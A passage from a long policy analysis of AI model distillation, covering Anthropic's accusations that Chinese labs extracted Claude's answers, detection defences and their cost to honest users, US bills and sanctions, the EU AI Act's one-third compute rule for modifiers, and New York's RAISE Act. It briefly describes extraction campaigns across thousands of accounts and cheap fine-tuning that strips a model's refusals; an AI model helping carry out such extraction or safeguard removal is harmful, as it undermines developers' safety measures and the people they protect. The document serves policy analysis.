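Part of the argument is true, because a student can't inherit the safeguards Anthropic runs on its hosted models. Whether a student loses the teacher's refusals is less clear. Distillation on harmless questions can weaken them, but R1's students refused nearly as often as comparable chat models, and any developer can add safety training. A student's refusals therefore depend mainly on its own developer, and permission from the teacher's developer doesn't affect the training. Students distilled with permission need the same testing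 and repair, including the cheaper models that Anthropic says the leading laboratories routinely distil from their own.

Anthropic also describes protections as being "stripped out entirely", which is misleading because a student model such as Kimi K3 never had Claude's protections. A better argument is that distillation adds ability to models that refuse less. Outside testers have found weak refusals in recent models from DeepSeek and Z.AI, but they can't tell how much of those models' ability came from American models' answers. A researcher could test this by training two copies of one base model, only one of them on Claude's answers, giving both the same safety training, and comparing their hacking skills and refusals.

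Anthropic describes campaigns aimed at coding, tool use and reasoning, skills that could help with cyberattacks. It doesn't describe any aimed at knowledge of biology, so its warning about biological weapons is less well supported.

There is better evidence for a separate claim about national security. AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026) describes a Reuters review of more than 80 Chinese papers and patents, which found that military researchers had trained domestic systems on outputs from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. This is a good reason for the American government to care about distillation, but it has little to do with lost refusals, since a military laboratory would decide for itself what its system should refuse.

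The American companies also have a commercial interest in the campaign. PYMNTS's *Chinese AI Firms Could Face Penalties for Copying US Models* describes their worry that less safe copies could take their customers and undercut their prices. Anthropic uses the accusations to argue for export controls on chips, a policy it already supported. These interests don't make the accusations false, but they help explain why Anthropic gave detailed evidence for its claims about who copied Claude and almost none for its claim about safety.

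### Defences and what they cost honest users

The simplest defence is to look for accounts that behave unlike ordinary customers, but an individual account may look normal. Anthropic alleges that Alibaba made 28.8 million exchanges through nearly 25,000 accounts in 45 days, which averages only about 26 a day per account. A developer can see the pattern only by comparing many accounts and finding near-identical questions about the same narrow skill.

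Mistakes are hard to avoid because distillers are rare. In an invented example, a developer has a million accounts, of which 2,000 belong to distillers. Its detector flags 90% of the distillers and 1% of everyone else:

2,000 × 0.90 = 1,800 distillers; 998,000 × 0.01 = 9,980 honest customers.

About 85% of the flagged accounts belong to honest users. If the developer asks all the flagged users to prove their identity, most of the honest ones lose a few minutes. If it silently gives them all worse answers, the honest ones pay for a product they aren't receiving and don't know to complain.

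According to SecureWorld, the agencies nevertheless advise developers not to tell suspected distillers when they alter the model's answers, because a distiller would switch accounts. The suggested alterations are less detailed reasoning, a different but still correct line of reasoning, or a change of style. The agencies do want developers to tell safety researchers and outside evaluators about these alterations. But a researcher who tests a model unannounced through an ordinary account could be flagged for sending thousands of similar questions and would then underestimate what the model can do.

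Developers can also reveal less to all users. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, reports that Anthropic introduced a feature in October that stops users from altering a conversation's history, which makes it harder to extract the model's reasoning. The feature could also block an honest developer who edits a conversation to remove a customer's personal details. Anthropic has also tightened checks on accounts for education, security research and start-ups because distillers had abused them, so honest students and security researchers now have to pass those checks too.

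These measures may be working. Z.AI had planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November, but on 23 November it instead released GLM-5.4, which it had built from an existing model. A person familiar with the matter told Reuters that improved defences against distillation were part of the reason for GLM-5.5's delay, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). The claim comes from one anonymous source, and a delay doesn't make the eventual model any safer.

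### Bills and sanctions

The main American proposal is the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which Representative Bill Huizenga introduced in April 2026. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* explains that the bill would require the government to assess "model extraction attacks", publish a list of those responsible and authorise sanctions against them. John Moolenaar, one of the two chairmen behind the House report on Chinese models, co-sponsored the bill. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 43–0, according to IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks*.

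The stated purpose of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) is to protect closed-source models owned by Americans, so the bill would do nothing about an unsafe model distilled from Qwen or gpt-oss. Center for Data Innovation's *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill* (2026) supports legislation because existing laws on hacking and trade secrets are probably too weak, but objects that the bill's definition of extraction relies heavily on breaches of terms of service. A developer could then widen the reach of federal sanctions by rewriting its own terms. An amendment drafted in the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) in June would make this reliance on developers' terms explicit by calling training that follows the owner's terms a legitimate research method.

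The bill had not become law by mid-November, when Hansen (2026), in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, was still urging Congress to pass it. Hansen also called for the government to put the accused laboratories on the Entity List, which restricts American exports to the organisations it names. Zhou reported in mid-October that the government had not listed them for distillation. Johnson (2026), in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*, describes a second, bipartisan bill that would have NIST, the federal standards agency, write guidance on defending against distillation.

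Since 19 November, the US Commerce Department has required licences to try to limit Chinese companies' use of large amounts of computing power from advanced American chips in overseas data centres. The rule may slow the training of new student models, but neither it nor any sanction could recall the published weights of Kimi K3.

Sanctions could also make student models harder to trace. A company that admits which American model it distilled would be giving evidence against itself, so it has a strong reason to keep no record. The Shanghai researchers could describe their use of o1 openly in 2024, but a laboratory at risk of being added to the Entity List would be foolish to do the same. Companies that build on its models would then lack the information they need to look for inherited faults.

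### What the teacher's developer owes

Suppose Aldine, from the homework-app example, also sells access to a closed model. An invented company, Elmet, collects a million of the model's answers through a reseller, trains a student model on them and publishes the weights. Corvo hosts the student model, Dunmore puts it in the app, and a pupil gets a dangerous answer.

Aldine has no contract with Corvo, Dunmore or the pupil. It could not have tested the student model before release. It can download the weights afterwards, as anyone can, but it can't correct or withdraw the model. Elmet knew which questions it had asked, chose the base model and could have tested the result, so it should bear the main responsibility even if it denies having used Aldine's model. Corvo and Dunmore could also have tested the student model without knowing anything about its origin.

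Aldine controls its own service, and only it has the records of who asked what, so it should make a reasonable effort to detect extraction. This is especially important because distillers may be paying Aldine for the answers, which gives it a financial reason not to look too hard. But no effort will catch every distiller. Fedasiuk notes that a ban on distillation is unenforceable because anyone who legitimately receives answers can turn them into training data. Aldine's failure to stop Elmet is therefore weak evidence that it was careless.

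It is harder to say how much of a model's written reasoning Aldine should hide. The reasoning helps distillers, but it also helps customers notice when an answer rests on a mistake. Aldine could reasonably withhold it from accounts it has good grounds to suspect of distillation. It should be slower to withhold it from everyone, and protecting a competitive lead is not by itself a safety reason to do so.

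Once Aldine has good evidence that a particular student was trained on its model's answers, it should warn others, which takes little effort. The warning should help the student's users as well as other developers. Anthropic shares technical indicators with other laboratories, cloud providers and authorities, which helps them catch distillers. A company hosting the student would also need to know which version of the teacher produced those answers, on what subjects and when, to check the student for any fault later found in that version.

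After that, Aldine should owe nothing more for what the student does. It lacks the knowledge and powers to monitor every unauthorised student, and if it had a duty to do so, it might close its service to anyone it couldn't vouch for. But it should still be responsible for harm caused by its own defences. If it gave suspected distillers subtly faulty code, the faults could end up in Elmet's model and then in the software of people who had never heard of either company. Shortening the reasoning or changing the style of answers carries much less of that risk, so a developer that alters its answers should keep them correct and safe, even for a customer it believes is stealing from it.

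## The European Union's one-third rule: when a modifier becomes a provider

The European Union's AI Act puts its main duties for general-purpose AI models, those that can competently perform a wide range of tasks, on the "provider". This is the company that develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name. Under the Act, another company may create a new model by modifying an existing one, but the Act doesn't specify when that company becomes the new model's provider. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) supply a test. The guidelines don't bind companies, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement of these duties on them.

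Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate models, order recalls and fine providers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Its AI Office has mostly relied on technical discussions with companies and plans to use its formal powers only when those fail, according to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*. The duties apply to companies anywhere in the world that offer a model in the EU, including as part of an app.

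### The test and the threshold

A modifier becomes the provider only if its changes significantly alter the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Systemic risk means large-scale harm, for example to public health or security, of a kind specific to the most advanced models. Such changes are hard to measure directly, so the Commission adds an indicative threshold. The modifier probably counts as the provider if

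C_modification > ⅓ × C_original,

where C is training compute in FLOP.

The Commission chose a ratio so that the rule would treat large and small models alike. For a model that uses all its parameters on every token, training compute is roughly

C ≈ 6 × P × D,

where P is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. If the modifier retrains all the weights, P is the same for both companies and cancels out, so the modifier reaches the threshold when it trains on a third as many tokens as the original developer did. For a model trained on 15 trillion tokens, that is 5 trillion. In the homework-app example, if Brack had 100 million tokens of tutoring conversations, it would need 50,000 times more. The Commission accepts that few modifications currently qualify and expects the number to grow. In its own summary of the guidelines, the European Commission describes modifiers as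 becoming providers only in exceptional circumstances.

A modifier that doesn't know the original model's training compute should try to estimate it. If it can't, the threshold is fixed at a third of 10²⁵ FLOP (about 3.3 × 10²⁴) for original models in the systemic-risk class and a third of 10²³ FLOP (about 3.3 × 10²²) for others. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP belongs in the systemic-risk class. The Commission treats training compute above 10²³ FLOP as a sign that a model is general-purpose, provided the model can generate language, or images or video from text. According to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the drafts, the general-purpose figure in an earlier working paper was 10²².

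The fixed thresholds are usually stricter than the ratio. If a developer trained a model with 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP and published that figure, a modifier could use up to 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP before becoming a provider. A modifier that could neither find out nor estimate the figure would reach its limit at a sixtieth of that amount. Companies planning heavy retraining therefore have a reason to ask for the figure, and upstream developers could help by publishing it.

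### Who did the modifying

The rule covers companies that are separate from the original provider and not acting on its behalf. When a developer sells fine-tuning through an API, it is unclear who modifies the model, because the customer chooses the examples but the developer runs the training and keeps the weights. The European Commission would decide case by case, and suggests that control over the weights may be an important factor, which would favor treating the developer as the modifier. If so, the fine-tuned version would be a later stage of the developer's own model, because the guidelines treat everything a provider does after the start of the main pre-training run as part of the same model's lifecycle.

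This result seems right, because only the developer, not the customer, can test or withdraw the new weights. Fine-tuning through an API would almost never reach the one-third threshold, so the result matters most for models in the systemic-risk class, whose providers must keep assessing the risks for as long as the model is in use.

A company can also become a provider without modifying the model. If the upstream developer has clearly ruled out distributing or using its model in the EU, a company that still builds the model into a product for the EU market becomes the model's provider.

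Purely internal use is generally exempt. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, a June 2026 paper from the Brussels think tank CERRE, points out that the exemption has vague limits. The exemption ends if the internal work is essential to a service the company sells, if it affects people's rights, or if the model is in the systemic-risk class. A model retrained for back-office work may gradually come to support a service for customers, possibly without anyone noticing.

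### What the new provider owes

Article 53 of the Act gives every provider of a general-purpose model four duties: to keep technical documentation for the authorities, to give information about the model to companies that build it into their products, to have a policy for complying with copyright law, and to publish a summary of the training content. A modifier that becomes a provider has the same duties, but only for its modification. It can add to the existing documentation by describing its changes and new data. If it is based outside the EU, it must also appoint a representative in the EU.

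If the original model was in the systemic-risk class and the modification passes the one-third threshold, the Commission presumes that the modified model is in that class too, and the modifier takes on the full set of extra duties. It must notify the Commission within two weeks, evaluate the model (including by adversarial testing), assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The Commission justifies this on the grounds that the original provider couldn't reasonably have foreseen how such a large modification would change the risks. The Code of Practice's provisions for similarly safe models might spare the modifier some of the testing.

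Companies could easily miss this distinction. *General-purpose AI models*, a guide by the law firm CMS, says that modifiers' obligations are limited to the modification. That is correct for ordinary models, but the guide doesn't mention the full duties that apply to a modified model in the systemic-risk class.

### Composer 2

Cursor says about a quarter of Composer 2's compute came from Moonshot's base model, so Cursor added about three times as much compute as Moonshot had used, which is nine times the one-third threshold. For Composer 2.5, with Cursor's share at 85%, the ratio is 17 times the threshold.

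Cursor's margin is large enough that disputes about what to count should not change the result. For models outside the systemic-risk class, the guidelines count only compute that contributes directly to updating the weights. It is unclear whether this includes the compute used to generate a model's many attempts during reinforcement learning, which can be a large share of the total. But Cursor would remain above the threshold as long as more than a ninth of its compute counted.

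The total is less certain, because Cursor has published no absolute figures. Assume that Kimi K2.5 uses about 32 billion of its 1.04 trillion parameters for each token, and that Moonshot trained it on about 30 trillion tokens in all. The Commission gives the 6PD formula for models that use every parameter each time. K2.5 doesn't, so the active parameters give a better estimate:

C_base ≈ 6 × (32 × 10⁹) × (30 × 10¹²) ≈ 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP

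C_total ≈ 4 × C_base ≈ 2.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP

On these assumptions, K2.5 is below the 10²⁵ threshold and Composer 2 is above it. The guidelines count the compute used to produce a model's starting weights toward its cumulative total, so Composer 2's total includes Moonshot's quarter. The result doesn't depend on the exact number of tokens, because with the same active parameters, Composer 2 would pass 10²⁵ if Moonshot had used more than 13 trillion tokens.

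If Cursor offers Composer 2 in the EU, it would therefore be the provider, and the Act would presume that the model is in the systemic-risk class. Cursor released the model after August 2025, so it can't use the August 2027 deadline for older models. Cursor would have to do adversarial testing, which the model's technical report doesn't describe.

Cursor could contest this by presenting benchmark results to argue that Composer 2 doesn't match the most advanced models, but the Commission won't accept safeguards as a reason to take a model out of the class. Cursor could also argue that the model isn't general-purpose, since Cursor's co-founder said it wouldn't help with taxes or write poems. The guidelines exclude models that can do only a narrow set of tasks, such as playing chess or transcribing speech. But they count code as a form of language, and Composer 2 started from a model with broad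 knowledge, so Cursor would need test results showing that the model had lost that breadth.

If Cursor won the second argument, it would owe none of the duties for general-purpose models. If it won only the first, it would still have to document its modification, which it probably couldn't do without naming the base model. But this documentation goes to the AI Office on request and to companies that build on the model, so Cursor's users wouldn't necessarily see it.

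The two thresholds also leave a gap. Suppose a developer trains a model with 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just below the systemic-risk threshold of 10²⁵, and another company adds 2 × 10²⁴. The modified model exceeds the systemic-risk threshold, but the modifier added only 22% of the original compute, so it isn't a provider under the one-third threshold. The original developer isn't responsible for the other company's training either. Any model trained with between 7.5 × 10²⁴ and 10²⁵ FLOP could cross the systemic-risk threshold this way. The Commission could still find that the systemic risk had changed significantly, because the one-third threshold is only indicative, but a modifier relying on it would not expect that.

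### A distilled student

Distillation gives a very different result. In the earlier example, Elmet trained a student on answers from Aldine's closed model without permission. Suppose Elmet starts from an open model with 8 billion parameters that was trained on 15 trillion tokens. Aldine's model took 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train and uses 40 billion parameters for each token. Elmet collects a million answers of 4,000 tokens each and trains on them once. Generating a token takes about a third as much compute per parameter as training on one, so the 6 in the formula becomes 2 for generating the answers.

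| Compute | FLOP | One-third test | 10²⁵ test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training the student's base model | 7.2 × 10²³ | The figure to compare against | Counts |
| Training Aldine's model, the teacher | 5 × 10²⁵ | Does not count | Does not count |
| Generating the million answers | 3.2 × 10²⁰ | Apparently does not count | Counts unless the answers are public |
| Training the student on the answers | 1.9 × 10²⁰ | Counts | Counts |

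Elmet would need 2.4 × 10²³ FLOP to reach a third of the base model's compute, about 1,250 times what it used, so it is not a provider under the threshold. The student's cumulative total stays at about 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP, far below the 10²⁵ above which the Act presumes systemic risk. If the guidelines counted the teacher's training, the total would be about 5.1 × 10²⁵ and the presumption would apply.

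The annex to the guidelines explicitly excludes the compute used to train the teacher. This is defensible, because one teacher can have thousands of students, most much weaker than it, and a student's developer often can't find out how much compute the teacher's training used. But it means a company can give its model valuable skills from an advanced model while using almost no compute that counts. The calculation also doesn't depend on whether the teacher's developer agreed to this use of its model.

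For the systemic-risk test, a developer must count the compute used to generate private training data, including answers it later discards. This hardly matters in Elmet's case, but it would if the same teacher generated 10 trillion tokens, enough to pre-train a model. That would take 8 × 10²³ FLOP, more than was used to train the student's base model. Elmet would have trouble estimating the figure, because Aldine may not reveal how many parameters its closed model uses. If Elmet published the answers, it could leave the compute used to generate them out of the count, even though the student would be the same.

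### What companies downstream are entitled to know

Under Article 53, a provider must give companies that plan to build its model into an AI system enough information to understand what the model can and can't do. According to the European Commission, this includes the intended tasks, the acceptable-use policy, the architecture, the instructions for integration, and the type and origin of the training data. The provider has to offer this information without waiting for a request and keep it up to date. Downstream companies can complain to the AI Office if the provider fails to do so.

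Evaluation results belong in the other set of documents, which the provider keeps for the authorities. A provider could reasonably treat weak refusals as a limitation it must disclose, but the Commission's list doesn't include refusal rates or a comparison with the parent model.

In the homework-app example, Brack's fine-tuning is far below the threshold, so Aldine remains the only provider of a general-purpose model in the chain. Dunmore, which builds the app, can learn about Aldine's original model but has no right under Article 53 to hear from Brack what the retraining changed. Aldine's information may be accurate, but it describes a model that Dunmore isn't using. Brack may not be entitled to that information either, because the duty covers companies that build the model into a system, and Brack only retrains it and passes it on.

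Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) notes that the forms the original provider fills in call for details of modified versions, but that the Act doesn't require modifiers to supply them. The provider has to get them another way.

### Licences and the open-source exemption

Providers of open-source models don't have to write either set of documents or appoint an EU representative. They still need a copyright policy and a public summary of the training content. Models in the systemic-risk class don't qualify for the exemption. Other models qualify only if the developer publishes the weights, the architecture and information on how to use the model, including its capabilities and limitations, and uses a licence that lets anyone use, change and share the model.

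The European Commission goes into some detail about which terms are compatible with this.

| Term or business practice | Effect on the exemption |
|---|---|
| Crediting the developer and keeping its notices | Allowed |
| Passing on the same or comparable terms | Allowed |
| Proportionate bans on uses that seriously threaten safety or rights | Allowed |
| Research or non-commercial use only | Loses it |
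| No redistribution | Loses it |
| A separate licence above a certain number of users, or for particular commercial uses | Loses it |
| Payment for commercial use or for use above a certain scale | Loses it |
| Access only through the developer's own paid or advertising-funded site | Loses it |

Google's Gemma 4, released under Apache 2.0, should qualify for the exemption if it is outside the systemic-risk class. Kimi K2.5 is less clear. Its licence restricts only large users, which resembles the user limits on the Commission's list, but they only have to display the model's name, and that probably counts as a requirement to give credit. Models under the newer licences that the House chairmen described, which make large commercial users negotiate a separate agreement, would lose the exemption.

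If K2.5 does qualify, Moonshot never had to write the technical documentation that Cursor is supposed to add to. The AI Office could then receive a detailed account of three-quarters of Composer 2's training, but only what Moonshot chose or was required to publish about the other quarter.

The exemption could also discourage developers from using their licences to require that modifiers rerun a set of refusal tests and publish the results, which would be a useful safety measure. The Commission defines the freedom to modify as a right to make changes without payment "or other restrictions", and its exception for safety terms covers dangerous uses but doesn't mention modifications. A developer that added a testing requirement might therefore lose the exemption and have to produce all the documentation. The Commission could solve this by adding proportionate testing requirements to the terms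 it allows.

### High-risk systems

A separate part of the Act covers AI systems, the finished products that contain models. It has stricter rules for high-risk systems, which include those for recruitment, some uses in education and law enforcement, and safety components of regulated products. Article 25 uses a system's purpose and its compliance with the rules, rather than compute, to determine who becomes the provider when somebody changes the system.

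CERRE describes two ways a company can become the provider of a high-risk system. The first is to substantially modify a system that is already high-risk, which means making a change that the original assessment didn't foresee and that either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the intended purpose. The second is to give an ordinary system a high-risk purpose. In CERRE's example, a company writes a prompt that makes a general chatbot rank job applicants from their CVs. This makes the company the provider of a high-risk system, even though it hasn't changed the model's weights.

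Dunmore's app probably isn't high-risk while it only explains homework, but it very likely would be if Dunmore sold it to schools for marking exams. A vague product description could also make it high-risk. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) reports that under the Commission's draft guidance, a system is high-risk if its provider presents it as broadly applicable and doesn't exclude high-risk uses.

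When another company takes over as provider in this way, the original provider must give it the necessary information, reasonable technical access and other help. This duty is much stronger than the one for models. The original provider can avoid it by clearly stating that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. Article 25 also requires suppliers of components for a high-risk system to agree in writing on what information and help they will provide. CERRE points out that this second duty has no such opt-out. It is unclear which rule prevails when a supplier has opted out of the first duty but somebody builds its system into a high-risk product.

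None of this applies yet. Mayer Brown reports that the Digital Omnibus, an amending law, postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as education and recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for safety components of products.

Even then, the rules will not deal well with combinations of changes. CERRE gives the example of a hypothetical hospital where one system scores patients' risk before surgery and others use the score to suggest anaesthetic doses and set alarm levels. The scoring system's supplier releases an update, allowed for in its original assessment, that makes the scores more accurate. The other systems now receive scores unlike those their makers tested them with and may work less well, although nobody has substantially modified any of them.

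### Cheap changes

The main advantage of the one-third threshold is that a company can calculate it from its own records before training begins. It also spares the many thousands of small modifiers who could never afford a full compliance programme. The Commission admits that compute is an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities. It chose the threshold because it expects this much training to change a model significantly, but it cites no experiments to support choosing one third over a tenth or a half.

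The more serious problem for safety is that many important changes fall below the threshold. Even the lower fixed threshold of 3.3 × 10²² FLOP takes about 19,000 hours to reach on one Nvidia H100 chip, by the guidelines' method. The fine-tuning attacks in the *Deep Ignorance* experiments took about 34 chip-hours, and other researchers have removed a model's refusals for under $200. Quantising a model requires no training, so it doesn't count as a change by this measure. *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act*, from artificialintelligenceact.eu, makes the same objection and adds that downstream companies may find compute difficult to measure.

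The test's wording covers more modifications than the one-third threshold does. Removing the refusals of a model in the systemic-risk class could well change its systemic risk significantly, however little compute that took. But the Commission's summary of the exceptional cases mentions only those above one third, so few modifiers will expect the wider reading.

Small modifications can also add up. Suppose five companies modify a model in turn, each adding 30% to the compute of the version it receives. The final model has about 3.7 times the original compute, but if each company compares its own training only with the model it started from, none of them becomes a provider.

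### Measuring behaviour instead

The Commission's research service published an outside study of an alternative, which is to measure how differently the modified model behaves. Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, propose two measures. For the first, an evaluator scores both models in four broad areas of ability and adds up the differences:

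d = Σ |original score − modified score|.

For the second, the evaluator gives both models the same multiple-choice questions and measures how often they choose the same answer, corrected for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than between two independent models.

Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer the first measure, because breadth is what makes a model general-purpose and the result depends less on the choice of questions. For lost refusals, though, the second would work much better. Suppose Aldine's model refuses 95 of 100 dangerous requests, and Brack's refuses 60 of those 95 and none of the others. Brack's tutoring data has left the four ability scores unchanged, so d is zero and the model doesn't count as new. But the two models agree on only 65 of the 100 requests (60 that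 both refuse and 5 that both answer). Chance alone would produce agreement on 0.95 × 0.60 + 0.05 × 0.40 = 0.59 of them, so

κ = (0.65 − 0.59) / (1 − 0.59) ≈ 0.15.

On dangerous requests, the two models behave almost as if they were unrelated. To detect this, an evaluator would have to include dangerous requests in the test and sort the free-text answers into refusals and non-refusals before comparing them. Pacchiardi and colleagues recognise that a model's tendencies, and therefore its risks, can change while its abilities stay the same. They suggest adding a profile of tendencies to the first measure but leave the details for later work.

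They also explain how to check whether compute is a good proxy. Researchers would use one method to modify several models at different strengths, measure how much the behaviour changed each time, and set a compute threshold only if compute predicted the change. They doubt that one threshold could work for every method, because some kinds of fine-tuning are far more efficient than others and removing a skill is much easier than adding one. They don't propose a threshold because they consider that a policy decision. Testing takes more work than counting FLOP, but a refusal test of a few hundred prompts takes little effort, and the modifier should be running one anyway.

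### Who should have the duties

The AI Act takes one of three approaches described in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025), which appeared a few months before the guidelines. A government could regulate modifiers directly, for example by making them test for new dangerous capabilities and report incidents. It could make upstream developers limit the risks of modification. Or it could publish voluntary guidance and clarify how existing liability law applies, without passing new rules. The guidelines don't cover the separate EU legislation on compensation for harm.

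Williams and colleagues recommend voluntary guidance for modifiers and rules that make upstream developers address the risks of modification. They would regulate modifiers directly only where modifications could still raise the risk to an unacceptable level despite these measures. Their caution is reasonable, since modifiers are numerous and often small, and may know too little about the original model to assess it. But upstream rules are much less effective for models with open weights. A developer can test what a hostile modifier might achieve, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, and can decide not to release the model. After releasing the weights, it cannot reliably stop others from removing the model's refusals.

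The direct duties that Williams and colleagues keep as a fallback therefore seem necessary for open models, but they should depend on risk. The EU's direct duties depend mainly on compute. They cover Cursor, which changed its base model heavily, but not a company that removes the refusals from a popular model and offers the result to millions of people.

CERRE's proposals concern high-risk systems, but two of them would also improve the rules for models. CERRE suggests that guidance on which changes matter should cover changes to safeguards, such as replacing a filter or moving a safety threshold, as well as changes to the model itself. It also suggests checking periodically whether a series of small updates has added up to a substantial one. That would help with the chain of 30% additions if somebody tracked the whole chain. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft are among the CERRE members that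 gave the project support or input, and the paper does argue for keeping routine updates outside the rules. But the periodic check would add to those companies' work, as CERRE acknowledges.

CERRE also wants the AI Office to clarify who must tell whom about a modification, because the Act doesn't appear to require a modifier to notify the original provider of a system. For models, a short notice to the next company would be more useful than one to the original provider. Brack could give Corvo the name of the base model, a description of the new training data and the model's refusal rates before and after the modification. That would take Brack perhaps a day, and Corvo could pass the notice on to Dunmore with the model.

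## New York's distillation clause and the American compute thresholds

Under the European guidelines, a student model's total excludes the compute used to train its teacher. But the first version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, a law on the most powerful AI models, covered some student models because of the teacher they had learned from. The legislature passed that version in June 2025. In March 2026 New York repealed it and adopted the wording of California's law, SB 53, which doesn't mention distillation. California's law has been in force since January 2026, and New York will enforce its own from January 2027.

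### What the 2025 version covered

Under the 2025 version, a model counted as a "frontier model" if its training used more than 10²⁶ operations and the compute cost more than $100 million. A model distilled from one of these also counted if the compute for the new model cost more than $5 million.

Five million dollars buys far less than 10²⁶ operations. The method in the EU guidelines gives about 1.75 × 10¹⁸ operations an hour for one Nvidia H100 chip. If a chip rents for $2 an hour (an assumed price), then

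(5,000,000 / 2) × 1.75 × 10¹⁸ ≈ 4.4 × 10²⁴ operations.

A distilled model could therefore count with about a twenty-third of the compute that other models needed.

The clause covered many more models than companies, though, because the duties fell only on a "large developer", which had to have trained at least one frontier model and spent more than $100 million in total on compute for such models. A company that spent $6 million distilling Claude, and had trained no other frontier models, would have produced a frontier model but had no duties. So the clause would have done little about most of the unauthorised distillation that American agencies later complained of, except where the distiller was already a large developer.

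The distillation clause mattered for the leading laboratories, which routinely distil their own big models into cheaper ones. Under the 2025 version, a laboratory needed a written safety protocol for a $6 million student model as well as for the larger model it was distilled from, and could not release either if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

The definition of distillation was also fairly narrow, covering only supervised learning that used a larger model, or its outputs, to train a smaller one with similar or equivalent capabilities. A smaller model that had learned only to write code might not have qualified. A model trained by reinforcement learning on a larger model's grades probably would not have qualified either. Anthropic accuses DeepSeek of collecting such grades from Claude, among other things. A regulator would also have had to show that distillation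 took place, which is hard to do from the finished model.

### The wording that replaced it

The current text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* defines a frontier model only as a foundation model (one with broad training data and a wide range of uses) that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. The count includes the original training run and later "fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" that the developer applies to "a preceding foundation model". When a company fine-tunes a student model on a teacher model's answers, the count includes the fine-tuning but not the teacher's own training, unless the student also started from the teacher's weights.

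The law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, presents the amendment as a move towards California's rules. It lists the main changes, including a cut in the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, but doesn't mention distillation. The new definitions don't explain why they omit the distillation clause either. Matching California is a reason for the amendment as a whole, but it doesn't show whether legislators objected to the clause itself.

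### Whose compute counts

The new wording is harder to apply when one company trains the base model and another modifies it. The duties apply to a "frontier developer". To be one, a company or individual must have trained a frontier model, or started to, and "the person has used, or intends to use" enough compute on it to meet the technical specifications for such a model. California's law has the same definition.

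On one reading, a company that modifies another company's model is a frontier developer only if it has used more than 10²⁶ operations itself. The base developer's compute counts when deciding whether the finished model is a frontier model, but not when deciding whether the modifier is a frontier developer. The words "the person has used" support this reading.

On the other reading, the base model's compute counts toward the modifier's total. The developer test refers back to the technical specifications, which include the counting rule. That rule starts with the original training run and doesn't require the same company to have carried it out. The legislature also wrote "a preceding foundation model" where it could have written "its own". A company that builds on someone else's weights is, in a sense, using the compute that produced them.

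Three invented companies illustrate why this matters. Farrow is an insurer that fine-tunes a very large open-weight model to handle claims and offers the result to its brokers. Garnet is a start-up that retrains a somewhat smaller open-weight model very heavily. Hollis distils a closed model, trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations, into a small open one.

| | Farrow | Garnet | Hollis |
|---|---|---|---|
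| Operations behind the base model | 2 × 10²⁶ | 6 × 10²⁵ | 7 × 10²³ |
| Operations the company adds | 10²² | 7 × 10²⁵ | 5 × 10²⁴ |
| Annual revenue | $3 billion | $200 million | $600 million |
| If only its own compute counts | Not a frontier developer | Not a frontier developer | Not a frontier developer |
| If it inherits the base's compute | Large frontier developer | Frontier developer | Not a frontier developer |

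Garnet's model took 1.3 × 10²⁶ operations to train, including the training of its base, so it is a frontier model. But on the first reading it has no frontier developer, because neither Garnet nor the company that trained the base used 10²⁶ operations, so nobody would have to report on it.

Farrow's case shows the opposite problem, because on the second reading an insurer would take on the same duties as OpenAI after about 6,000 hours of work on a single chip. Farrow could argue that its fine-tuning wasn't a "material" modification, and the definitions don't explain that word. It might also not know how much compute went into the base model. The EU's guidelines give a fixed figure for modifiers who don't know this, but New York's definitions include no such figure.

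The first reading is probably right. It fits the ordinary meaning of "used" and California's instructions for reviewing the definition, which focus on developers that are themselves at the frontier of AI development, and an insurer is not. But Morrison Foerster's summary counts "any subsequent modifications to a preceding foundation model" without specifying who made them, so a company in Garnet's position would do well to ask the regulator before relying on either reading.

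Hollis is not covered on either count, because its student model's compute totals only 5.7 × 10²⁴ operations. Under the 2025 version, the model would have counted as a frontier model because its compute cost about $5.7 million. Hollis would still have been far below the $100 million that made a company a large developer, so for a firm like this one, the repeal changed only the model's classification.

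Composer 2 falls outside the American laws too. Its estimated total of 2.3 × 10²⁵ operations passes the EU's systemic-risk threshold but is less than a quarter of the 10²⁶ threshold in New York and California. Composer 2.5 would total roughly 3.9 × 10²⁵. If the model Cursor announced with SpaceXAI uses ten times as much, it would pass 10²⁶, and Cursor's American duties could begin when it stops building on another company's model.

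### What a covered developer owes for a modified model

New York divides frontier developers by revenue. A developer is "large" if it and its affiliates together took in more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. That revenue can come from any business, so an insurer could qualify. Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, follow it, and send the state regular summaries of the risks from their internal use of the models. Smaller developers mainly have to publish a short report on each model and report serious incidents within 72 hours.

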